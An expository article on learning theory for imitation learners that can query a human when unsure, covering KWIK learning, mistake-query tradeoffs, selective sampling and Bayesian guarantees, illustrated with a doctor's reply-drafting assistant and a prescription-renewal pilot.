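# Worst-case and Bayesian guarantees for learners that ask a human when unsure

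## What does a learner promise when it may ask a human instead of acting?

In imitation learning, a program (the imitator) learns to act as a particular person (the demonstrator) would, from examples of that person's choices. Usually, the imitator trains on these examples first and then works alone. In a second arrangement, the demonstrator remains available, and at every step the imitator either acts on its own or queries the demonstrator, which means that it lets the person choose and learns from the choice.

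Two bodies of theory give guarantees for a learner that may ask a human instead of acting. One, which includes KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning and selective sampling, bounds errors and queries on every possible sequence of inputs. The other is Bayesian. The designer assigns probabilities to possible demonstrators in advance, and the guarantee is weaker if the real demonstrator was given a lower probability.

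### Acting and asking

Suppose an assistant answers patients' messages for a doctor. Large health systems already use language models to draft such replies, and the drafts often differ from what the doctor would have written. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote in about constant nausea. The software drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician discarded the draft and asked whether she could be pregnant.

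The study behind that story, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), compared drafts from six language models with clinicians' replies. Even after the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 144,000 past conversations, only about 15% of an average draft's content matched the expert clinician's reply. The models did particularly badly at asking patients for more information.

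At that hospital a clinician edits the draft before it goes out. Suppose instead that the assistant may send some replies itself. Each step then runs like this:

1. A message arrives. The assistant also has the record of everything that happened before.
2. The assistant decides whether to query the doctor.
3. If it queries, the doctor deals with the message and the assistant sees what she chose. If it does not, it sends its own reply and never finds out what she would have written.

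*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the protocol. At step $t$, the learner sees a state $s_t$ and chooses $q_t$, which is 1 for a query and 0 otherwise. It then observes the product $a^m_t q_t$, where $a^m_t$ is the action of the demonstrator (the paper's term is "mentor"). The product is the demonstrator's action after a query and an uninformative zero otherwise. In some papers, the demonstrator's action takes effect directly, while in others the learner sees it and then acts. In KWIK papers, querying is called abstaining, or saying "I don't know".

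The last clause of step 3 makes the problem hard, because the assistant gets no correction after a bad reply. In textbook online prediction, the right answer arrives after every guess, so the learner can at least learn from a bad one. The assistant also can't choose which messages it receives, whereas in active learning a program picks the examples it wants a person to label.

### Errors and queries

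Every theorem in this area bounds both a measure of error and the number of queries, or how fast queries become rarer. For a KWIK learner, an error is an answer that misses the truth by more than a set tolerance ε. Plaut and colleagues use regret, the expected reward the demonstrator would have collected minus the learner's. Bayesian imitation theorems often compare the learner's probability of each reply with the demonstrator's, because a doctor may answer the same message differently on different days, and a good imitator should match those probabilities.

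A learner can easily limit either its errors or its queries if it ignores the other. An assistant that forwards every message to the doctor makes no errors but saves her no work. If it forwards none, it never sees her choices and has nothing to imitate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) write in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that their accuracy theorems would be uninteresting without their limit on querying, since an imitator that always asked would satisfy them. Plaut and colleagues therefore treat regret and queries as separate objectives and require both to grow more slowly than the number of steps.

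A pilot in Utah provides estimates of both quantities for a working system. Doctronic's AI system there renews existing prescriptions or escalates the request to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. In roughly 6.5% of all requests, then, the system would have gone ahead when the first reviewer wanted more information, and in 8.7% it asked needlessly. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

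When a second physician looked at the pilot's disputed renewals, the share that at least one of the two found appropriate rose to 97%. Some of the "errors" were therefore disagreements between doctors, and the error count depends on whose choices the system is supposed to reproduce. The pilot also began with far more feedback than the act-or-query protocol allows. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase, so the company learns what a doctor thinks of the renewals as well as the escalations. The second phase cuts the checks to a 10% sample. A learner in that protocol gets no checks on the steps where it acts, so a theorem has to bound errors that nobody measures.

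Adjusting the threshold for asking can always reduce the number of queries, but it also increases the number of errors. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. The state office, in a data sheet that TechTarget quotes, welcomed overcaution in a new system but wanted less of it in the long term. The theorems are meant to show that a learner can make few queries and few errors, because it learns enough from its queries to stop asking.

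### Why AI safety researchers took up the question

AI safety researchers took up the problem because they worried about single mistakes. *Reliable prediction*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, starts from a powerful but not especially reliable system that predicts how a human would answer yes-or-no questions. The goal is to use its predictions where they are reliable and collect the human's real answers everywhere else. The entry argues that standard learning theory gives bounds too weak for this when the stakes are high, because the inputs in use may not resemble those in training and one wrong prediction can be a catastrophe.

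Each half of that complaint applies to a different standard framework. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies labelled examples and must then do well on new inputs from the same fixed distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. In the mistake-bound model, the inputs can be anything, even chosen by an adversary, and the learner makes only a limited number of mistakes in total, but the last mistake can come at any time and do any amount of harm.

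A companion entry, Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, gives an example of how far an average error rate can mislead. A system answers 100,000 questions a day, a human has time to answer one of them, and the day goes badly if even one of the system's answers is unacceptable. If errors occur independently at a rate of one in 100,000, about 63% of days go badly. Reducing that to one day in a hundred would require an error rate of about one in ten million.

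Inputs drift for ordinary reasons, but also because people adapt to the learner. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine a classifier that tells Soviet tanks from American ones. When the Soviets learn of it, they start disguising their tanks, and the training pictures are no longer representative. Spammers likewise change their messages to get past spam filters, and patients who notice which wording gets a quick refill from a doctor's assistant would presumably start using it. Taylor and colleagues therefore wanted an unusually strong guarantee, that a system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period, and they cited KWIK learning as a precedent.

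Trial and error is a safe way to learn only if no single mistake does too much harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes this, explicitly or tacitly. In a problem Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the learner's experience distinguishes them. No algorithm can solve this problem alone, because the only way to find out which action is which is to try one, and that may be the disaster. A person who already knows can solve it with one answer. This is a strong argument for queries, but it depends entirely on the person knowing.

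### What the learner assumes about the person

The theorems begin with a model class Π, the set of possible demonstrators that the learner considers. Each member π assigns a probability to each thing the demonstrator might do next, given everything that has happened so far. The theorems need this restriction because nobody can prove a useful bound about a demonstrator who might do anything. If a doctor's reply to each message had no connection with her earlier replies, the assistant would have to ask every time.

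A Bayesian designer adds a prior, which gives every member of the class a positive weight $w(\pi)$ before any data come in. The weights sum to one. The class may be infinite as long as one can list its members. Cohen and colleagues give the example of all programs that compute a policy, each with a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Under that prior, a demonstrator who takes 100 more bits to describe starts with a weight smaller by a factor of $2^{100}$, so the weight of a realistic human could be extremely small.

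Data turn the prior into a posterior, the updated set of weights:

$$w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t:\,q_k=1}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$ and $a_k$ is the action at step $k$. The product runs over the queried steps only.

Suppose the class contains three models of the doctor, which predict that she asks about pregnancy in 90%, 50% or 10% of cases when a young woman reports nausea, and the designer gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A message of this kind arrives, the assistant queries the doctor, and she asks about pregnancy. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum gives posterior weights of about 0.47, 0.39 and 0.13, so the model that started with the smallest weight now has the largest. If the assistant had replied without querying her, the weights would not have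 changed, because its own choice is no evidence about hers.

Both families of theorems assume realizability, which means that the true demonstrator is in the class. For a Bayesian learner, this means that the prior gives the true demonstrator a weight above zero.

### Three kinds of bound

Write $L(\pi,\mu)$ for the expected number of errors, or of queries, when the demonstrator is π and the environment is μ. The environment is whatever produces the inputs, in this case the patients. Leaving aside that some theorems hold with high probability instead of in expectation, a guarantee can take three forms:

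- Worst-case: $L(\pi,\mu)\le B$ for every π in Π and every μ, with the same $B$ throughout.
- Prior-weighted: $L(\pi,\mu)\le f(w(\pi))$ for every π in Π and every μ, where $f$ grows as the weight shrinks.
- Prior-averaged: $\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,L(\pi,\mu)\le C$.

| Kind of bound | Which inputs | Which demonstrators | Which randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Every sequence, including one that an adversary picks step by step | Every one in the class, with a single figure for all | Noise in the demonstrator's answers and the learner's own coin flips |
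| Prior-weighted | Every environment, including one that reacts to the whole history | Every one in the class, with a larger figure for those of small prior weight | Random choices by the demonstrator, the learner and the environment |
| Prior-averaged | Depends on the theorem | None in particular; the figure is an average over the prior | All of the above, plus the draw of the demonstrator from the prior |

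A made-up example shows how these guarantees differ. Suppose the class contains 1,000 equally weighted doctors, and an assistant makes no errors with 999 of them and 500 with the last. Its prior-averaged error is only 0.5, but a worst-case bound of ten errors rules it out. Whether a prior-weighted bound rules it out depends on $f$. Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds tend to scale with $\log(1/w)$ for ordinary Bayesian prediction and with $1/w$ for methods that predict using only the most probable model. Ignoring constants, the logarithmic bound allows about 7 errors with each doctor, which rules out this assistant, while the reciprocal bound allows 1,000, which does not.

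Of the three forms, the prior-averaged one has the longest history in Bayesian learning theory. In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) draw the target from a prior distribution and call their model "Bayesian or average-case". *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more cautious variant. Nature draws the truth from a prior $P$ that the designer does not know, the designer holds a different prior $Q$, and the learner should do almost as well, on average over $P$, as if it had known $P$. For this to be feasible, $Q$ must give every possible truth $f$ at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $P$ gives it, which the talk writes as $Q(f)\ge P(f)/k$ for some constant $k$.

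Bayesian theorems can handle hostile inputs too, though the names in the table may suggest that only worst-case theorems do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda place no restriction on the environment, which can be random, can depend on the entire past, and never has to reset. They call this "a mundane point", because an imitator doesn't need to predict the environment. The assistant must know what the doctor would reply to a message, but not which message comes next. The environment can therefore include a patient who studies the assistant's replies and writes messages to confuse it.

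Their stronger results also require a condition they call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator may respond differently depending on who chose an action. A patient who writes more curtly once she suspects that software is answering her would violate it. The condition still allows a great deal of malicious behavior.

The two families differ in how they treat the demonstrator. A worst-case theorem gives the same guarantee for every doctor in the class, while a prior-weighted theorem gives a good guarantee for doctors the designer thought likely and a poor one for those thought unlikely. With a finite class of $N$ doctors and equal weights, this difference disappears, because every weight is $1/N$ and every doctor gets the same guarantee, $f(1/N)$.

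"Worst case" also covers less than it seems to. The definition in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) lets an adversary choose the function that the learner has to predict, but only from the learner's own hypothesis class. If the true function lies outside that class, the cap on "I don't know" answers should still hold, but the learner's predictions no longer have to be accurate. A learner could then use up its questions and keep answering with no guarantee of accuracy.

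Real people probably do lie outside the learner's hypothesis class. The talk from MIRI explains that the learner must be able to represent its hypotheses, and the actual universe is too large for it to represent. Seegmiller and colleagues list a clinician's relationship with the patient among the things that may shape her reply. If every model in the class works from the message and the chart alone, the class does not include a doctor whose reply also depends on remembering how frightened this patient was last spring, and neither a worst-case nor a prior-weighted bound applies to her.

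## How can a learner avoid errors on every possible sequence of inputs?

A learner can avoid errors on any sequence of inputs if it acts only when all the models it still considers possible agree, and asks a human otherwise. KWIK theory studies how many queries this takes. The number is small for some model classes, but for others the learner has to ask about nearly every input.

### The KWIK rules

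KWIK learning grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Li and colleagues motivate it with the example of a program that repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three paths. The cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features, but the program isn't given the weights. It first takes the middle path, at a cost of 13, fits weights to the observed costs, and estimates a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths. It therefore stays on the middle path forever. The top path costs only 12, but the program never takes it and so never gets data that contradicts its estimate.

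A more careful program would check whether its data determine the cost of every stretch. The features of one stretch of the top path are not a linear combination of those already observed, so its cost could be anything, and the program should observe it. With $d$ features this happens at most $d$ times, because each new observation is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and $d$ independent observations determine all the weights.

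The formal definition turns "go and look" into a query. Before a run starts, the learner and the environment both know the model class, which KWIK papers write $H$, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks the true function $h^*$ from $H$, and may pick the worst one. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The environment picks any input $x$ it likes, and can take everything the learner has done so far into account.
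2. The learner either predicts a value $\hat y$ or says "I don't know".
3. If it predicts, $\hat y$ must be within ε of the true value $y=h^*(x)$. A single miss makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it says "I don't know", it observes $y$, either exactly or with noise.

An algorithm KWIK-learns $H$ if, whatever the environment does, a run fails with probability at most $\delta$ and it outputs "I don't know" at most $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$ times. Ideally, $B$ grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe $H$.

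The failure probability δ covers the entire run. If δ is 1%, then in at least 99% of runs the learner never makes a prediction that is off by more than ε, however long the run lasts. The cap on queries doesn't depend on the length of the run either, but the queries can come at any time, and an input that the learner is unsure about may not appear for years. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a KWIK learner as one that assigns infinite loss to a mistake and finite loss to a query.

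### Asking whenever the models disagree

When the class of models is finite and the answers contain no noise, a simple method works, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm. The learner keeps a list, known as the version space, of the models that fit every answer so far. If all the models on the list agree on an input, the learner gives their answer. If they don't, it asks the human and then deletes every model that was wrong.

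The true function is never wrong, so the learner never deletes it from the list. When every model on the list agrees, their shared answer is therefore the true function's answer, and the learner is correct. The learner queries only when at least two models disagree, so at least one of them is wrong and the learner deletes it. The list starts with $|H|$ models and always keeps the true one, so the learner queries at most $|H|-1$ times.

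Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One of its $n$ regular patrons is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he is there. Another is a peacemaker, who prevents any fight if he is there too. The learner sees which patrons are in the bar and has to predict whether a fight will break out, without knowing who is who. With four patrons (Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan) there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. One possible run looks like this:

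| Patrons in the bar | Pairs predicting a fight | Pairs predicting none | Learner's move | Outcome | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob | 4 | 8 | Query | Fight | 4 |
| Cat, Dan | 0 | 4 | Predict no fight | No fight | 4 |
| Ann, Cat | 1 | 3 | Query | No fight | 3 |
| Ann, Dan | 1 | 2 | Query | Fight | 1 |

After three queries, only one pair remains, with Ann as the instigator and Cat as the peacemaker. On the second evening, four pairs were still possible, but the learner could predict safely because all four led to the same outcome.

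The theorem allows up to 11 queries here, but the learner always makes fewer because its first query removes at least three pairs. With 20 patrons there are 380 pairs, so the learner makes at most 379 queries, whereas one that memorized the outcome for each group might have to ask about all 1,048,576 possible groups.

A learner may also need only a few queries even when the class is infinite. Suppose the unknown function gives the distance from each point on a map to one hidden location. There are infinitely many possible locations, but Li and colleagues show that three queries are enough, because three circles whose centers aren't on one line meet in at most one place.

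### Why halving makes fewer mistakes

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs far less information. The halving algorithm also keeps a version space, but it always answers, using the majority vote of the models. When it is wrong, at least half of the models were wrong, and it can delete them. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) explains that this limits the number of mistakes to $\log_2|H|$. For the bar with 20 patrons, the bound is 8 mistakes, compared with 379 queries for enumeration.

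Halving does not flag its mistakes in advance. It can err only on inputs where models in the version space disagree, but it is also right on many of those inputs. Even a large majority can be wrong, because an adversary can make the one dissenting model the true one. To flag every possible mistake, a learner would have to flag every disagreement, which would make it the enumeration algorithm.

Halving also needs corrections, which the act-or-query protocol doesn't provide. A halving assistant would therefore never delete the models that caused its mistakes, and it could repeat a mistake with every similar message.

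Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, points out that any KWIK learner can be turned into one that always answers. The new learner guesses wherever the old one would have said "I don't know", so it makes at most $B$ mistakes if the old one made at most $B$ queries. The reverse conversion can require vastly more queries than the original learner made mistakes.

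### Classes that force the learner to ask

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give a simple class on which this happens. In the doctor's assistant example, suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe each message and the doctor phones the patient for exactly one of the $2^{20}$ combinations. A learner that may make one mistake can predict "no call" until it is wrong, and the mistake reveals the combination. A KWIK learner has to query on every combination it hasn't seen before, since any of them might be the one that needs a call, and in the worst case it makes 1,048,575 queries.

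Allowing the learner a small probability of failure barely reduces the number of queries. Suppose the combinations arrive in a fixed order and the one the doctor wants to be called about comes last. At every earlier step, her answers so far are the same as they would be if she wanted to be called about the current combination instead. A learner that fails in at most a fraction δ of runs with every possible doctor can therefore say "no call" at that step with probability at most δ, and "call" with probability at most δ. It has to query with probability at least $1-2\delta$. At δ = 1%, the learner still queries on at least 98% of the combinations, on average.

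Ordinary rules can require as many queries as a rule with one strange exception. Suppose the doctor renews a prescription without a visit if the last appointment was at most $a$ days ago, where $a$ is between 0 and 1,023. A learner that could choose its own questions would ask about 512 days, then about 256 or 768, and would find the cutoff in ten questions. A KWIK learner has to take requests as they come. If the first patient's appointment was one day ago, the next patient's two days ago, and so on, each approval rules out only one cutoff, and the learner may need all 1,023 queries.

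Sayedi and colleagues state that the bound of $|H|-1$ is tight if every subset of at least two models has some input on which exactly one member differs from all the others. The environment can then choose inputs so that each query rules out only one model. A designer with a prior might hope to use fewer queries on implausible models, which is the idea behind Bayesian versions of KWIK.

### When the person's answers vary

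Enumeration deletes a model after one wrong answer, which makes sense only if the doctor always gives the same reply to the same message. If her replies vary, the learner has to estimate their probabilities from the individual replies it observes. For a single kind of message, this is like estimating the bias of a coin. Li and colleagues show that $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ queries are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$. For example, 185 queries are enough to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

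Repeating this for every kind of message would not work, because an adversary can keep sending new kinds. Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, avoid this by testing models instead of messages. They imagine someone who has just moved to a town with several weather forecasters. Each morning every forecaster gives a probability of rain, and each evening the newcomer writes down whether it rained. The forecasters stand for $K$ candidate models, one of which gives the true probabilities.

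The learner scores each model by its squared error. If the true probability is $p$, the model predicts $h$, and the observation $z$ is 1 or 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-z)^2\big]=(h-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term is the same for every model, so the true model has the lowest score on average. The three earlier models of the doctor gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% that she asks about pregnancy. If the 90% model is true, their average scores are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.73. A single reply can favor a wrong model, but the ranking becomes clear over many replies.

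At each step the algorithm compares the predictions of the surviving models:

1. If all of them lie within ε of each other, the learner predicts the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. The true probability is one of them, so the midpoint is close enough.
2. Otherwise it queries. For every pair of models that differ by at least ε/2 on this input, it records which one scored better on the answer.
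3. Once a pair has built up a large enough batch of such comparisons, the learner deletes the model with the worse total.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's predictions are all accurate and the number of queries is

$$O\!\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}\right).$$

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from the noise in a single comparison. If a wrong model differs from the true one by $g$, it scores worse by $g^2$ on average, but one answer can change the difference in scores by up to $2g$ in either direction. Averaging over $b$ answers reduces that noise to roughly $g/\sqrt{b}$, which is smaller than $g^2$ once $b$ exceeds about $1/g^2$. The learner only compares models that differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$, so a batch of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

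The logarithm arises because the learner makes many comparisons and must never delete the true model. The chance that a comparison gives the wrong result falls exponentially with the size of the batch, so adding only about $\ln K$ to the multiplier makes each error $K$ times less likely.

The remaining factor $K$ comes from the number of candidates. When the learner queries because two models differ by more than ε, the true model must be at least ε/2 away from one of them, so every query adds to the record of some pair that includes the true model. Only $K-1$ of the roughly $K^2$ pairs include the true model, and each of those needs only one batch.

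With 1,000 candidate models, an accuracy ε of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 1.2 million queries before constants, compared with 999 in the noise-free case. Making the failure probability ten times smaller adds only 20%, while halving ε multiplies the total by four. Better analysis can't improve much on this, because Diuk and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order. In the environment they use for the proof, the learner has to eliminate the wrong models one by one, and each elimination is as hard as determining which of two slot machines pays better.

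Diuk and colleagues' experiments gave more encouraging results. In a simulated stock market, a program using the method had to discover which variables affected which others, and it did about as well as a program given this information at the start. They chose the method's batch size, only seven samples, by trying different values, so the experiment shows that the method can be useful but doesn't test the guarantee.

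### Trading mistakes for queries

Sayedi and colleagues found a range of compromises between enumeration, which makes no mistakes, and halving, which makes no queries. Their learner is allowed $m$ mistakes. On each input, it counts the models that predict the minority answer. If there are few, it gives the majority answer, because a mistake would eliminate nearly all the models. Otherwise it queries, because either answer would eliminate many models.

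With 1,024 possible cutoffs for prescription renewals and a budget of one mistake, the dividing line is $\sqrt{1024}=32$. Until the first mistake, each query removes at least 32 cutoffs, so there can be at most 32 queries. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 cutoffs, and enumeration then finishes the job with at most 30 more. For a general budget, the number of queries is at most

$$(m+1)\,|H|^{1/(m+1)}.$$

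Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg you have to go up floor by floor, but with two you can skip floors and, when the first egg breaks, use the second to search the floors you just skipped.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, work out the best possible trade for any given class. The original Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that always answers. The extended version, $E(V,m)$, is the number of mistakes and queries together that an adversary can force when the version space is $V$ and the learner may make at most $m$ mistakes. For a finite class one can compute it step by step. Write $V_x^+$ and $V_x^-$ for the models in $V$ that answer yes and no on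 $x$. Then $E(V,m)=0$ if only one model is left, and otherwise, for $m\ge1$,

$$E(V,m)=1+\max_x\,\min\Big\{E(V_x^-,m-1),\;E(V_x^+,m-1),\;\max\big(E(V_x^+,m),E(V_x^-,m)\big)\Big\}.$$

The maximum is over the inputs on which the models disagree, from which the adversary picks the worst. The learner then has three options. It can predict yes, and if it is wrong, it continues with the models that predicted no and one fewer allowed mistake. It can predict no, and if it is wrong, it continues with the models that predicted yes and one fewer allowed mistake. Or it can query, which avoids a mistake but lets the adversary choose the worse of the two answers. The optimal learner picks the option with the lowest worst case. When $m=0$, it can only query, and $E(H,0)$ is the number of KWIK queries for a class with yes-or-no answers and no noise.

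For the 1,024 cutoffs, the two results give these figures:

| Mistake budget | Query bound (Sayedi and colleagues) | Exact worst case, mistakes plus queries (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from allowing the first mistake or two. But for some classes, a learner cannot trade queries for fewer mistakes. Suppose the doctor follows a standard protocol except in up to five unusual situations, out of an unlimited number of possible ones. A learner allowed five mistakes needs no queries, because it can follow the protocol and note each exception after getting it wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri's theorem implies that if the learner is allowed only four, no finite number of queries is enough. Real doctors surely make exceptions like these, so I expect the zero-mistake guarantee to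 be unattainable for many realistic classes.

Enumeration, halving and the general compromise can also require too much computation, because they all go through the version space, which may contain exponentially many models. Sayedi and colleagues therefore give faster methods for particular classes. Suppose there are $n$ symptoms, and the doctor phones a patient who has at least one symptom on some unknown list. The learner gradually settles which symptoms are on the list and which are off it. If a message contains any symptom known to be on the list, or only symptoms known to be off it, the learner knows the answer. Otherwise, it queries if exactly one symptom in the message is unsettled, and predicts a call if two or more are. Each query settles one symptom and each mistake settles at least two, so a learner that makes $M$ mistakes makes at most $n-2M$ queries. The usual bound for a learner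 that always answers is $n$ mistakes.

All of these compromises assume that the learner sees the right answer at every step, including the steps where it predicts, as *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out. The assumption does no harm in pure KWIK learning, where a prediction is always right and the answer would add nothing. But when mistakes are possible, an assistant that sends a wrong reply and never hears about it can't shrink its version space, so it may repeat the same mistake a thousand times despite a budget of one. For the act-or-query protocol, the table therefore shows how much allowing mistakes would help if someone reported every one of them.

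### Limiting what the adversary controls

Another way to make the problem easier is to assume that an adversary chooses only some of the inputs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of ordinary inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An adversary can insert as many other inputs as it likes, and the learner can't tell which are which. The learner is penalized for mistakes on every input, but for abstentions only on the ordinary ones.

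This assumption makes far more classes learnable. If cutoffs can be any real number, an adversary with full control of the inputs can force unlimited mistakes. With injected inputs, a class is learnable if it has a finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs on which its models can produce every pattern of yes and no. For cutoffs, $d$ is 1. Much as in the earlier compromise, which *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) also describes, the learner predicts when a mistake would eliminate a substantial part of the version space, and otherwise abstains.

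Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs makes at most $d\log(1+T)/\log(4/3)$ mistakes over $T$ steps and, on average, abstains on no more than two ordinary inputs. For a million steps and $d=10$, that is about 480 mistakes. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance, the best balance is on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$ mistakes and $\sqrt{dT}$ abstentions on ordinary inputs, or about 3,200 of each in the same example, ignoring constant factors. They prove that no learner can improve on that rate for every class.

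These results fit the doctor's assistant less well than they may seem to. The model doesn't penalize abstaining on an injected input, but if abstaining means asking the doctor, an attacker could fill her day with queries. The feedback also differs. In one version of the model the learner sees the right answer at every step, and in the other it sees the answer only if it predicts, which is the reverse of the act-or-query protocol. Blanchard and colleagues have in mind a processor that guesses which branch a program will take, and running the program reveals the answer anyway.

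### The class must contain the truth

All of these guarantees assume realizability, and the bar example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose Ann and Dan both start fights, and Cat can stop them both. No model in the class has two instigators, but all four evenings in the table would have turned out the same. The learner would still make its three queries and conclude that Ann is the only instigator. When Bob and Dan come in without Cat, it wrongly predicts a quiet evening, because no remaining model predicts a fight.

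The enumeration algorithm can sometimes detect that its class is wrong, because the answers to its queries may eliminate every model. But it stops querying once the remaining models agree, so it can't eliminate any more. With a single pair left, it will never ask about the bar again or learn about Dan. Szita and Szepesvári's *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes the requirement that the true function be in the class.

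## Can a learner that asks rarely be safe when the inputs are chosen against it?

Selective sampling drops KWIK's requirement that every answer be right. The learner may make mistakes, and the theorems bound either the total number of mistakes or the learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than a standard of comparison such as the demonstrator. Such a learner can often ask fewer questions, but a bound on the total doesn't limit the damage from any one mistake. Limiting that damage requires the further assumption that advice about one input is almost as safe to follow on similar inputs.

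### Asking when the prediction is close

Suppose the assistant only has to predict whether the doctor would phone a patient. It describes each message by a list of numbers $x$, keeps a list of weights $w$, and computes the weighted sum $\hat p = w\cdot x$. A positive sum means that it predicts a call. The size of the sum, $|\hat p|$, is the margin, and a large margin means a confident prediction. This is the Perceptron, a classic method that normally sees the right answer after every prediction. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, adapted it to a learner that sees an answer only when it asks:

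1. The learner predicts yes or no from the sign of $\hat p$.
2. It queries with probability $b/(b+|\hat p|)$, where the designer chooses $b$.
3. If it queried and its prediction was wrong, it adds $x$ to the weights when the right answer was yes, and subtracts $x$ when it was no. Otherwise the weights stay as they are.

With $b=0.5$, the assistant asks every time when the margin is zero, half the time when it is 0.5, and one time in ten when it is 4.5.

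Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, whether or not the learner finds out about it. The standard of comparison is any fixed list of weights $u$ that one might have chosen with hindsight. If $u$ gets every answer right with a margin of at least $\gamma$, and no input is longer than $X$ (as a vector), then the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{\|u\|^2\,(2b+X^2)^2}{8b\,\gamma^2}.$$

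This holds for every sequence of inputs, however long. If no weights separate the data by the margin, the bound gains a second term, which grows with the total amount by which $u$ falls short of it. With inputs and weights of length 1, a margin of 0.1 and $b=0.5$, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes on average, which is also the standard bound for a Perceptron that sees every answer.

The proof tracks half the squared distance between the learner's weights and a scaled-up copy of $u$. This quantity starts at 50 in the example and can't go below zero. Each correction reduces it by at least $b+|\hat p|$, but a mistake is corrected only if the learner happens to query, which it does with probability $b/(b+|\hat p|)$. Confident mistakes are therefore corrected less often, but the guaranteed reduction from each correction is larger. The product of the probability and the guaranteed reduction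 is $b=0.5$, so each mistake reduces the quantity by at least 0.5 on average, whatever its margin, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 100.

That does little to protect a patient whose message the assistant gets confidently wrong. Suppose the margin is 4.5 in the wrong direction and the same message, of length 1, keeps arriving. Each correction moves the margin by 1, so the assistant needs five corrections and makes 30 mistakes on average before it gets the message right. The adversary also has to choose each input and its right answer before the learner decides at random whether to query. If it knew the outcome in advance, it could save the inputs that cause mistakes for the steps without a query.

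The theorem gives the expected number of queries only as the sum of the query probabilities, which depend on the learner's margins. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues list an informative upper bound as an open problem, but their inequalities imply a lower bound. With inputs of length 1, the margin after $K$ corrections is at most $\sqrt K$. In the example $K$ averages at most 100, so the probability of a query averages at least about 4.8%, however long the learner runs. A second version of the algorithm tunes $b$ automatically, using a constant $\beta$, and queries with probability at least $\beta/(\beta+1)$ on every step, which is one half for $\beta=1$.

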